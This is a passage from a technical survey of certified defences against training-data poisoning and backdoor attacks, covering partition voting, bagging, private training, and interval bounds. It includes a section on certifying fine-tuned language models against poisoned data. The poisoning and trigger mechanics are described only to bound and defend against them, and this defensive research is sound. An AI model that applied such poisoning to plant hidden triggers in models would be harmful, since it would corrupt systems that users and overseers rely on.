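If the attacker can change labels but not images, each network can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split among the networks. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version of DPA does this. It sorts the images without using their labels and assigns them to pieces in turn, so the pieces are almost equal in size. Changing a label does not change an image's position in the sorted list, so each flip affects only one network. The defender learns features once from all the images without labels, then trains each network's final layers on the labels in its own piece.

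A classifier needs far fewer labels when its features are already good. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pieces, a single classifier trained on about 50 labels was right 76% of the time, and the vote was right 89% of the time. The median certificate was 392 flips, compared with 175 for the label-noise method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. On MNIST with 3,000 pieces it was 645 flips, compared with fewer than 200 for that method, and on traffic signs with 400 pieces it was 176. With 50 pieces on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 25 flips, the most that 50 votes can certify, so it was limited by the number of voters rather than their accuracy.

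Levine and Feizi took this to its extreme on the digits 1 and 7 by giving each of 13,007 voters a single label. A standard clustering method first divided the unlabelled images into two groups, and each voter used its label to decide which group contained the 1s. The classifier correctly labelled 95.5% of test images, and all of these predictions were certified against flips of up to 5,952 labels (45.8%). The result depends on clustering separating the two digits without labels. The labels then only have to establish which group is which, and an attacker must corrupt almost half of them to reverse the answer.

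### Random subsamples

Bagging, an older way of combining models, trains each model on s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available. The ensemble returns the class that a model trained this way is most likely to predict. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging has its own robustness certificate.

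Suppose the attacker replaces r examples. A random subsample contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)ˢ. With 60,000 training images, subsamples of 100 and 100 replaced images, this probability is about 85%. The other 15% of models may change their votes from the winner to the runner-up. If pA and pB are the probabilities of these two classes, the winner is safe when

pA − pB > 2(1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ).

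Jia and colleagues derived this condition from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, as Cohen and colleagues did for noisy images, but the likelihood ratio is much simpler here. Subsamples that include an example the attacker removed can occur only before the attack, and those that include an example the attacker added can occur only after it. All other subsamples are equally likely before and after. The worst possible learner predicts the winner on every subsample that can occur only before the attack and the runner-up on every subsample that can occur only after it. A longer formula covers attacks that also change the size of the data set.

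Jia and colleagues proved that the certificate is tight if nothing is known about the learning algorithm except the two probabilities. For any larger attack, some algorithm with the same probabilities loses its majority or ends in a tie.

Unlike DPA's certificate, this one has a chance of being wrong, because nobody can train a model on every possible subsample. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the probabilities for all 10,000 test images. To keep the chance of any error below 0.1%, they divided that allowance among the images and classes. Each bound can then have only a one in a hundred million chance of being wrong, so even a unanimous vote shows only that the probability is at least about 98.2%. With subsamples of 100 on MNIST, this limits the certificate to about 390 replacements. A fixed allowance also suits a fixed test set better than a running service. Wang and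 colleagues point out that a service receives new inputs indefinitely, so its chance of having issued a wrong certificate keeps growing.

On MNIST, bagging with subsamples of 100 had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against an attacker who could modify, delete or insert 100 training examples. On the digits 1 and 7, it certified 97% of test images against 50 changes. Jia and colleagues found that neither differentially private training nor randomly flipping both features and labels could certify any test images against that many changes.

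The guarantees of bagging and DPA are harder to compare because the two methods count attacks differently. Wang and colleagues report that DPA certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned examples, and bagging less than 40%. But Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change, while DPA counts it as two. Against ten replacements, DPA's figure is about 34%, so its advantage may disappear. The order does reverse on MNIST, where DPA with 1,200 pieces certified 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions but only 86.5% against 100 replacements, compared with 91.1% for bagging. The base networks also differed, so the certificates account for only part of these gaps.

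### In what sense this is smoothing

DPA developed from randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi's earlier defence against attackers who change a few pixels of a test image. Randomized ablation erases most of the image at random, classifies the rest, and takes a vote over many such copies. If the attacker changed only a few pixels, most copies contain none of them. The network can distinguish erased pixels from genuine ones, whereas random replacement values would mislead it. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 changed pixels with erasure and one with random replacement.

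The same method protects a training set if training examples take the place of pixels. The noise then consists of leaving out most of the examples, and the base model includes the training step. Bagging fits this description almost exactly. Unlike RAB's noisy training sets, most of bagging's subsamples contain no poison.

DPA replaces the random choice of each model's training data with a fixed split. Levine and Feizi consider 60,000 labels, of which 200 are flipped, with each model using 50. If every model chose its 50 labels at random, 15.4% of models would use at least one flipped label. If the labels are instead split into 1,200 separate pieces, the flips can affect at most 200 pieces, or 16.7%. The winning class therefore needs a slightly larger lead, but the defender can count every vote, so there is no sampling error to allow for.

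People usually use bagging to improve accuracy, which calls for much larger samples. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to train each model on half the data. Samples that large would be useless for certification, because a single poisoned example would be in the training data of half the models.

### Getting more from the votes

DPA's proof assumes that every poisoned example switches a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, gets a better bound by training several models on each example. It divides the data into kd small buckets and puts each bucket in d of the kd training sets. As in DPA, each training set holds about 1/k of the data, and each example is used to train 1/k of the models.

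The gain comes from checking the votes of the models that share a bucket. Suppose 16 models share a bucket, of which 10 vote for the winner, four for the runner-up and two for other classes. If the attacker makes all 16 vote for the runner-up, the winner's lead falls by two votes for each of the 10 and by one for each of the last two, a total of 22. A bound that ignored how these models vote would have to allow for a loss of 32. The certificate for r poisoned examples adds up the r largest such losses. The tightness result for bagging does not rule out this improvement, because the defender now uses more than the overall vote shares.

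Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, without lowering clean accuracy. These gains required 32 times as many models as DPA. On MNIST, it took 38,400 networks to raise certified accuracy from 77.1% to 80.2% against 300 changes to the training data.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) got similar gains from DPA's existing models. In a plain vote, models that predict neither of the two leading classes do not affect which of those classes wins. A run-off adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

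Suppose that 100 models give 40 votes to "cat", 30 to "dog", 16 to "horse" and 14 to "deer", and that "cat" wins ties. The plain vote certifies "cat" against five changed votes. If 25 of the 30 models that chose "horse" or "deer" score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the run-off against "dog" by 65 to 35, and the attacker must change 16 votes to reverse it. However, the attacker can also eliminate "cat" in the first round by lifting both "dog" and "horse" above it, which takes 13 changes, or try to get a different opponent into the second round. If "cat" would beat "horse" and "deer" by wide margins, eliminating "cat" in the first round is the easiest attack, so the run-off certifies 12 changes.

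Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many samples an attacker would need to poison for each route, and certify the prediction against any attack smaller than the lowest of these numbers. Adding a run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST and about 3 points on the other two data sets. For CIFAR-10 with 250 pieces, training took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation, which trains 16 times as many models. The run-off helps most against large attacks, but it slightly lowers clean accuracy because models that misclassified the image also vote in it.

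Much larger improvements came from training several networks on each piece with different random seeds and averaging their scores. With 50 pieces, 32 networks on each and a run-off, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20 changes was 47.6%, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of networks. Most of that gain comes from the averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points to the averaged models on CIFAR-10. Doubling the networks per piece from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy from 27.5% to 47.6%, but the same doubling on traffic signs changed it by less than half a point. Something other than the extra seeds may therefore have contributed to the CIFAR-10 result.

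### Choosing the subsets by hash

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines ordinary bagging with a fixed set of models, where the attacker knows which examples each model used. Random sampling gives some examples to more models than others. If 100 models each train on a random hundredth of CIFAR-10, the average image reaches one model, but about 30 images reach six or more. An attacker who picks these images needs about ten to reach a majority of the models. In the paper's experiments, certified accuracy was 19% against five changes to the training data and zero against ten.

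Hash bagging prevents this by using several hash functions. Each function divides the data into separate pieces, so that an example reaches exactly one model within each division. On CIFAR-10 with 100 models, hash bagging certified 54% of test images against five changes, 46% against ten and 23% against 25.

The method works with any number of models and any subset size, whereas DPA allows only combinations that use each example once. But when Chen and colleagues varied both, certified robustness was highest where the subsets together used each example once, which is DPA. The figures above come from that setting, so they show the gain from using separate pieces instead of random subsets, not an improvement over DPA.

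### Many predictions at once

A pointwise certificate assumes that the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test image. In practice, one poisoned training set has to produce all the errors. Wang and colleagues describe two test images for which an attacker can make either prediction wrong, but not both. Neither prediction can be certified, so certified accuracy is 0%, even though at least one of the two will be right under any single attack.

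Chen and colleagues calculate the largest number of predictions that one attack can change. They give each model a variable that is 1 if the attacker reaches it and 0 if not, limit how many variables can be 1, and search for the combination that changes the most predictions. This integer program is too hard to solve exactly for a large test set, so they split the test images into small groups, find the worst attack on each group, and add up the results. The total is a valid but looser bound, because it allows the attacker a different attack for each group. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer to solve. With groups of one image, the method reduces to pointwise certification.

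On CIFAR-10 with 100 models and five changes, the pointwise certificates left 2,315 of 10,000 predictions open to attack, and the collective bound reduced this to 1,863. Guaranteed accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.7% against five changes and from 23.2% to 26.4% against 25. On Electricity, a two-class data set, the number of predictions that one change could alter fell from 142 to 85. Like other guarantees about averages, a collective certificate does not identify which predictions are safe.

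### The price of small pieces

Each of the k networks trains on only 1/k of the data, which limits the total training time. Levine and Feizi report that training all 50 CIFAR-10 networks took about 75 minutes on one GPU, and training 1,000 took about five hours. However, every prediction requires running all k networks.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates the largest usable number of models by dividing the size of the data set by the number of examples the learner needs. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Dividing the data also reduces accuracy more for some kinds of data than for others. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks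 that classify items using the links between them. When the links were divided among more than about 30 pieces, the vote became less accurate than a model that ignored links.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model reduces this problem, because each small piece of data only has to adapt a model that is already trained. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained a language model with about one billion parameters to choose among 150 external tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 pieces of 100 and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median certificate was 249 changed examples, close to the limit of 250, but it covers only the fine-tuning data, not poisoned pretraining data. Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds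 per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though enough hardware could run them in parallel.

Longer text is harder to certify because the models vote on each token (a word or part of a word), and changing one token affects all the tokens after it. Ghitu and Wicker also split data on human preferences between responses into 20 pieces. For one of their models, the certificates guaranteed an average of about six tokens against one changed example, and half a token against nine.

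Many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Forcing a particular output takes more changes than altering the output at all. Suppose 20 models give 12 votes to one token, five to a second and three to a third. An attacker can put the second token ahead by changing four votes, but must change seven to win with a harmful token that has no votes.

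Splitting the data also helped against attacks too large to certify. When an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, enough to poison every piece, the most effective attack on a single model succeeded 49% of the time. The same attack succeeded 6% of the time against the ensemble.

### Whether the pieces need to be so small

DPA assumes that a single poisoned example can change a model's vote to any class, which is often far too pessimistic. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, then found the smallest total that would overturn the majority. With strongly regularized, very wide networks on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten pieces and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 pieces and 82 with 1,200.

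A single model trained on all the data could do even better. On the digits 1 and 7, it kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

These results apply to models that are already hard to influence. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 ordinary linear classifiers had a median certificate of 392 flips on CIFAR-10. Both figures from Mohgaonkar and colleagues are lower, even though they used a more lenient median that counts only correctly classified images. Using fewer, larger pieces also requires proving how far each model can shift when some of its training data changes, which is much harder for ordinary deep networks than counting votes.

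## The case for certifying training and test randomness together

A backdoor attacker changes the training data and later adds the trigger to the test input. Separate certificates for poisoning and test-time perturbations do not rule out this attack, because each holds only if the attacker changes just the training data or just the test input. Suppose a class has 70% of a two-way vote, and either the poison or the trigger alone could cut its share to 55% at worst. Both certificates hold, but the two changes together might cut the share to 40% and reverse the prediction.

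*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) defines a joint guarantee for training and test data. A prediction meets it if it stays the same for every combination of a training set within r changes of the defender's and a test input within distance ρ of the one received. RAB's certificate compares two training sets with the sticker on the real stop sign in both cases, while a joint certificate also covers removing the sticker. If the sticker and the number of poisoned examples are within the limits, the poisoned model classifies the stickered sign as a clean model would classify the clean sign.

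To prove this, the defender randomizes both the training set and the test input. The hard step is calculating how far an attack on both can shift their combined distribution.

### Random subsamples and random flips

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published BagFlip in 2022. As Rose and Oprea describe it, BagFlip draws a random subsample of the training data with replacement, as bagging does, and then gives each feature and label in the subsample a small chance of being replaced by a random value. It adds the same feature noise to the test input. Each feature must take one of a few values, such as black or white for a pixel.

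This noise has a simple likelihood ratio. Suppose that every pixel is black or white, there are two classes, and the noise flips each pixel and label with probability 0.1. Wherever the attacker changed a value, the noisy result is nine times as likely under one version of the data as under the other. If the attacker changed t values, the ratio for the whole noisy data set is a power of nine, with an exponent between −t and t. The defender can therefore sort all possible outcomes into 2t + 1 groups and apply the Neyman-Pearson argument to each group. The number t depends on how many poisoned examples land in the subsample, so the defender repeats the calculation for each possible number of poisoned examples and weights each result by the probability of that number.

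The calculation depends on the details of the noise. BagFlip treats the label as one more feature, so if an attacker can change labels, the number of classes must equal the number of feature values, and BagFlip must flip labels and features at the same rate. It therefore cannot certify a ten-class task with black and white pixels against such an attacker. It also measures an attack only by the number of features changed, so a faint pattern over a whole image counts as a change to every pixel.

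Gaussian noise would suit faint patterns better, but the grouping no longer works with it. Each of the 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible subsamples of 100 examples from 60,000 gives a Gaussian distribution with a different centre, so the likelihood ratio no longer takes only a few values. With this approach, every new combination of noise and threat model would need its own derivation.

### How private training limits an attacker

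Differential privacy already has rules for combining different sources of randomness. The standard private training method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes for each one the change in the model's weights that would most quickly reduce its error (the gradient), and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD modifies each step in three places:

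1. It includes each training example in the batch independently, with a small probability γ.
2. It shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed clipping length.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients, with a standard deviation of z times the clipping length.

Clipping stops any example from shifting the sum by more than one clipping length, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. This protection extends to the trained model's predictions, because they depend on the training data only through the noisy steps.

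Privacy theory usually bounds the effect of changing one training example, but an attacker may change many. Group privacy extends the bound by applying it to each change in turn. If one change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, then r changes can multiply it by at most e^(rε). For a vote over privately trained models, this bound certifies the prediction as long as pA, the probability of a vote for the leading class, exceeds e^(2rε) times pB, the probability of a vote for the runner-up. With ε = 0.1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certificate covers up to ten changes.

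*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses group privacy to limit the damage from poisoning. The attacker knows the data and the learning algorithm but not the random draws, and may alter, add or delete up to r examples. The attacker's loss, which is never negative, measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. The paper proves that if the learner is ε-differentially private, r changes cannot reduce the expected loss below e^(−rε) times its value without poisoning. With ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 7 changes to halve the expected loss and 24 to cut it to a tenth.

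The bound is weaker for learners that also need the additive allowance κ, such as DP-SGD, because each change adds a larger allowance than the last. If κ is 0.00001 and the cost starts at half its maximum, the lower bound reaches zero at 86 changes and gives no guarantee from there on. Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on two simpler private learners, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. The attacks did less damage than the theory allows, so the true protection may be stronger than the proof shows.

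An expected cost is an average over the training noise, so a bound on it does not guarantee that any particular prediction stays the same. Liu, Cullen and colleagues provided this guarantee in 2023 with pointwise certificates for DP-SGD. They also bounded the effect of all the changed examples together, instead of one at a time, using Rényi divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions and are easy to add up over many training steps.

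Saxena and colleagues found an error in that group bound. The bound relies on a theorem for groups that can shift the sum of gradients by at most one clipping length, but r examples can shift it by up to r clipping lengths. With z = 3 and ten changed examples, the noise is three clipping lengths, which is only 0.3 times the shift the attacker can cause. Certificates computed from the original bound can therefore overstate the number of changes they cover.

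The corrected bound is valid but loose. With γ = 0.00256 and 100 changed examples, 23% of batches contain at least one changed example, and most of those contain only one. The bound allows for a shift of 100 clipping lengths in every such batch.

### Keeping the whole privacy profile

A single pair of ε and κ is also a poor summary of a randomized procedure, because the same procedure satisfies the privacy definition for many pairs, with a smaller κ at a larger ε. The privacy profile κ(ε) gives the smallest valid κ for every ε, including negative ε.

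Saxena and colleagues proved that the profile contains the same information as the hypothesis-testing view behind Cohen and colleagues' certificate. That view uses a curve showing the lowest possible rate of missed attacks at each rate of false alarms. Each pair of ε and κ gives a straight line that the curve cannot go below. A single line touches the curve at one point at most, but the lines for all values of ε together trace the whole curve.

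For Gaussian noise on a single image, the guarantee from one line can fall below the exact worst case. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and a perturbation of length 0.5, the line for ε = 0 has κ = 0.38 and guarantees the top class 52% of the vote. The line for ε = −0.78 has κ = 0.62 and guarantees 61%, which is the exact worst case.

The certification condition chooses the best line separately for the winner and the runner-up:

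max over ε of e^(−ε)(pA − κ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − pB − κ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the smallest share the winner can have after the attack. The second is one minus the largest share the runner-up can have. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when the winner is still ahead.

If the two views are equivalent, the reason to prefer the profile is that it is easier to compute. DP-SGD takes thousands of noisy steps, and noise is also added to the test image. The combined curve has a formula when every part is plain Gaussian noise, but the formula no longer applies when batches are chosen at random. The profile can be computed from the distribution of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio alone. These logarithms add up over the steps, so a computer can find the distribution of their total by repeated convolution, the standard operation for adding independent random quantities. Saxena and colleagues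 used Google's differential privacy library, which rounds the distributions so that the result is an upper bound on the combined profile.

The analysis replaces the high-dimensional gradients at each training step with the worst one-dimensional case. If the attacker removes some examples, the number that would have been in the batch follows a binomial distribution, and each one moves the centre of a Gaussian by one clipping length. Added examples move the other distribution's centre in the opposite direction. Each batch's shift therefore matches the number of changed examples it could contain, which avoids the looseness of the corrected Rényi bound.

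A limit of r additions or removals covers r + 1 cases, from all removals to all additions. Saxena and colleagues certify each case separately, because a single profile covering all of them would correspond to an attack worse than any real one. They prove that the resulting certificate is tight if nothing is known about the model except its vote shares.

### What the training noise can cover

Saxena and colleagues used z = 3 and batches of about 128 images to fine-tune networks pretrained on ImageNet. In their main tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they trained for eight epochs (passes through the data). The new calculation gave higher certified accuracy than the Rényi approach. They also observed that, with so much noise and such small batches, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of z/γ clipping lengths.

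That observation leads to a rough formula. For E epochs, r additions or removals are equivalent to moving the centre of a Gaussian cloud by

(r/z)√(Eγ)

standard deviations. On CIFAR-10 with eight epochs, each change contributes about 0.048. A vote of 90% to 10% can withstand a shift of 1.28, so it covers about 26 changes. With 15 epochs, the longest training run that Saxena and colleagues tested, the same vote covers about 19.

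Partition aggregation certifies more changes than DP-SGD for the same vote. If 90 of 100 networks choose the winner and the other ten choose the runner-up, the certificate covers up to 40 insertions or deletions. DP-SGD's advantage is that every model learns from the entire training set, so its models may agree more often. But the defender has to train many such models to estimate the vote, whereas partition aggregation trains each of the 100 networks on a hundredth of the data.

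### Adding noise to the test image

Once the defender has a profile for the training noise, a joint certificate requires only one more convolution. The defender trains a model with DP-SGD, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the test image, and records the prediction. Repeating all three steps gives the vote shares used in the certification condition.

In the Gaussian approximation, the attacker's total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared training and test shifts. With the CIFAR-10 settings above, a vote of 90% to 10% and σ = 0.5, the certificate covers 26 training changes if the test image stays the same, and 16 if the attacker also adds a trigger of length 0.5. If the trigger is longer than 0.64, the certificate covers no training changes.

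Partition aggregation can use the same test noise. Saxena and colleagues describe it as a random procedure that picks one of k pieces, trains a network on it, and classifies a noisy copy of the test image. If the attack reaches r of the pieces, the combined profile is

r/k + (1 − r/k) κ(ε),

where κ(ε) is the profile of the test noise alone. The first term treats every network trained on a poisoned piece as lost. The second applies the usual smoothing argument to the rest.

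Suppose there are 100 pieces, the winner has 90% of the vote, and the trigger's length is half the standard deviation of the test noise. If the attacker poisons 20 pieces, then in the worst case all 20 had voted for the winner, which leaves it with 70 of the remaining 80 votes, or 87.5%. The trigger can reduce that share to 74%, which is 59% of the original 100 votes, so the winner keeps its majority.

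The defender can train the 100 networks once and reuse them for every test image, because the only randomness is in choosing a network and adding noise to the image. With DP-SGD, the defender can also keep a collection of trained models, but each one requires a full training run with its own noise.

Saxena and colleagues count a replaced example as one change in this formula, although it can affect two pieces under Levine and Feizi's hashing. Rose and Oprea derive the same profile in their own framework but count the affected pieces.

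### A separate limit for each kind of change

Adding and removing whole examples is a broad threat model. A defender may know more, for instance that the attacker can alter images only slightly or cannot change labels. Rose and Oprea describe the attacker with four limits:

- the number of training examples that the attacker can change;
- the size of the change to each one's features;
- the size of the change to each one's label;
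- the size of the change to the test input.

The attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them. Each prediction gets a certified region, covering combinations of poisoning and trigger size, instead of one radius. The region shows how much protection against poisoning would be lost with a larger trigger.

The defence draws a random subsample of the training data and adds noise to its features and, if needed, its labels. It also adds noise to the test input. Unlike DP-SGD, it works with any training algorithm, because all the randomness is in the data.

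To certify a prediction, Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging a convex function of their likelihood ratio. The defender first computes upper bounds on several f-divergences between the original and attacked noise distributions. The defender then solves a small optimization problem that covers all vote shares consistent with these bounds for the winner, the runner-up and the remaining classes combined. If the winner leads in every case, the prediction is safe.

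The most useful members of the family are the hockey-stick divergences, which equal the privacy profile after a simple adjustment. Dvijotham and colleagues proved in 2020 that the full set of these divergences gives the best certificate possible from the vote shares alone. The two methods therefore use the same test, but differ in where they add noise and how they bound its effect.

### Bounding a sum of many clouds

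Rose and Oprea avoid BagFlip's unmanageable likelihood ratios by comparing one subsample at a time. For each set of positions the defender might draw from the data set, they pair the noisy subsample from the original data with the one from the attacked data. The attack doesn't affect which positions the defender draws, so both members of a pair have the same probability. For any f-divergence, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence within the pairs.

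Most pairs are equivalent for this purpose. With Gaussian noise, the distance depends only on the number of poisoned examples in the subsample, c, and on the length of each change. If each poisoned image can change by length a and the test image by length ρ, the centres of a pair are at most

√(ca² + ρ²)/σ

standard deviations apart. A subsample of size s therefore needs only s + 1 calculations, one for each value of c from 0 to s, weighted by binomial probabilities.

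In this example, the attacker can alter 300 of 60,000 MNIST images, each subsample contains 100 images, and σ = 0.5. About 61% of subsamples contain no poisoned images and 30% contain one. The table gives the lead the winner needs in a two-way vote when the test image is unchanged.

| Largest change to each poisoned image | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| Length 0.5 | 33 points |
| Length 1 | 57 points |
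| Length 2 | 76 points |
| Any change | 79 points |

The last row is the ordinary bagging certificate, which assumes that one poisoned image is enough to control a model. Noise greatly reduces the required lead when the changes are small, but makes almost no difference when they have length 2. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in their MNIST experiments with this noise level and subsample size. Their certificates covered many more poisoned images than bagging's when each change had length at most 1, but nearly the same number when the limit was 2.

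Triggers are harder to certify against because subsampling keeps poison out of most models, but every model receives the altered test image. In the same example, a trigger of length 0.5 requires a lead of 68 points even without poisoning. If 300 training images are also poisoned, each changed by up to 0.5, the required lead rises to about 77 points. Adding the two separate requirements would instead give 101 points, a lead no vote could reach.

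### Earlier certificates as special cases

With no noise, the method exactly reproduces the bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues for replaced examples. With random flips, it exactly reproduces BagFlip's certificate and takes less time to compute. BagFlip's preparation time grows with the cube of the number of features, while the new formula depends on the number of features an attacker can change. RAB's certificate follows when the subsample is the whole training set and the limit applies to the total change. For randomly flipped labels, the method gives a tight certificate, but the defender must train models to estimate the vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this by using linear regression.

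Averaging over pairs can make the bound looser. Rose and Oprea show that the bound is exact for an observer who sees the noisy data and also knows which examples the defender drew. In ordinary bagging, this extra knowledge adds nothing if the examples are all different, because the observer can already tell which ones were drawn. Noise can hide which examples were drawn, so models that receive only the noisy data may be more robust than the certificate guarantees. BagFlip's certificate has the same weakness.

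The accounting for DP-SGD similarly favors the attacker by adding up the evidence from every noisy training step, as if the observer had seen them all, although the prediction depends only on the final model.

### Measured regions and missing tests

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment, all from random starting weights. In the backdoor test on the digits 1 and 7, their method kept a useful certified accuracy after RAB had lost it. That test used subsamples of 100 images, so with 2% of the training images poisoned, each subsample contained two poisoned images on average.

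In separate tests, the attacker could change the features and labels of training examples but not the test image. On the digits 1 and 7, adding heavy noise to both features and labels extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images.

Gaussian noise was the best general choice. When the limit applied to the sum of the absolute pixel changes, uniform noise was competitive up to about 1.2% poisoning. From 1.5%, Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, was slightly better than Gaussian noise. Plain bagging had the highest accuracy without an attack.

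None of these experiments covers the most familiar backdoor, in which the attacker adds a trigger to training images, gives them a false label, and uses the trigger at test time. The backdoor experiments kept all labels correct, and those with false labels did not alter the test image. The theory allows all four limits at once, but improving on bagging's protection against false labels requires label noise, which helped only on two-class tasks.

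Saxena and colleagues cover this attack because their threat model lets an attacker add examples with any features and any label. Turning an existing image into a poisoned one counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so a limit of 26 changes allows 13 such images. The certificates do not cover poison in the ImageNet data used for pretraining.

They also tested adding Gaussian noise to the training images before DP-SGD, as a defense against attackers who can alter those images only slightly. In their proof, the image noise multiplies the privacy profile by a factor that is 0.38 when the length of the attacker's change equals the noise's standard deviation. The factor is valid if that length measures the combined change to all the altered images, but the experiments appear to apply it to each image separately. If 100 images each change by one standard deviation, the combined length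 is ten standard deviations and the factor is almost 1. The image noise would then add practically nothing in this proof, so the certificates for this threat model may be too large. Rose and Oprea's formula avoids the problem by making the distance grow with the square root of the number of poisoned images in the subsample.

No experiment has compared the two approaches directly. Rose and Oprea compared their method with bagging and RAB but not with private training, and the published accuracies are hard to compare because some come from pretrained networks and others from newly initialized ones. Neither approach accounts for how the learning algorithm responds to the particular training set.

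## The case for bounding ordinary training directly

A defender can keep ordinary training, without noise or voting, and calculate how much an attacker's changes to the training data can alter the trained model.

### Bounding the average loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) bounded ordinary training directly for linear classifiers in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their defender discards outliers, such as examples too far from the centre of their class, and then trains as usual. The attacker can add examples but not alter existing ones.

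Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, a penalty for predictions that are wrong or only barely right. The trained model's total therefore cannot exceed that of any other model θ on the same data. If the attacker adds s poisoned examples for each clean one, then θ's total loss per clean example is at most

(average loss of θ on the clean data) + s × (largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter).

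Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is also below this value. Every θ gives a valid bound, and Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest. The worst examples they find during this search form a real attack, and the loss it causes is often close to the bound.

Turning this into a bound on test loss requires assuming that the clean training data represent new data well and that the filter removes few clean examples that matter. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers average performance rather than individual predictions.

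With 30% poisoned data, the bound on test error was 7% for distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%. On film reviews described by 89,527 word features, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, because having so many irrelevant features allows harmful examples to pass the filter.

These figures assume a filter that knows the true class centres. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison shifted them enough to raise the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, a 2018 follow-up, found that a small fraction of poisoned data often defeats such filters. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so designers can use it to compare defences but not to certify a model trained on suspect data.

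### An interval around every parameter

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify individual predictions of neural networks. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter and update both at each training step, so that the interval contains every value an allowed attack could produce. After training, they compute the range of each class's score over all parameter values in the intervals. They certify a prediction if the top class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest.

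A one-parameter model shows how the intervals grow. The model predicts θx and is trained on four examples, all with x = 1 and with labels 1, 2, 2 and 3. The loss is the squared error, so the average gradient is 2(θ − 2). Training starts at θ = 0, and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. The attacker may change one label by up to 1.

On clean data, the first gradient is −4, which moves θ to 0.4. The attacker can shift the average label by up to 0.25 in either direction, which shifts the gradient by up to 0.5, so the gradient lies between −4.5 and −3.5. After one step, θ is between 0.35 and 0.45.

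At the second step the gradient also depends on where θ lies in that interval. It ranges from −3.3 to −3.1 with clean labels, and from −3.8 to −2.6 with the altered label. The method subtracts a tenth of the highest gradient from the lower limit and a tenth of the lowest gradient from the upper limit:

- new lower limit: 0.35 + 0.26 = 0.61
- new upper limit: 0.45 + 0.38 = 0.83

The width has grown from 0.10 to 0.22, but part of this growth is artificial. The lower limit combines θ = 0.35 with a gradient that can occur only when θ = 0.45. The values θ can reach run from 0.63 to 0.81.

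This error compounds. Real training pulls every value of θ towards the average label, so the true range never becomes wider than 0.5, but the calculated interval widens by 20% plus 0.1 at every step. Its width reaches 2.6 after ten steps and 18.7 after twenty.

The bounds are even looser for neural networks. Each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs, so the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. The method also picks the most damaging training examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker must choose one set for all of them.

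### What the attacker may change

The method covers attackers who alter up to n examples in each batch, changing each one's features and label by a limited amount. It also covers attackers who replace up to n examples with anything they like, but the defender must then clip every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, because a replaced example could otherwise have an arbitrarily large gradient. If the attacker replaces 1% of a batch and κ = 0.05, the replacements can directly shift each component of the average gradient by at most 0.001.

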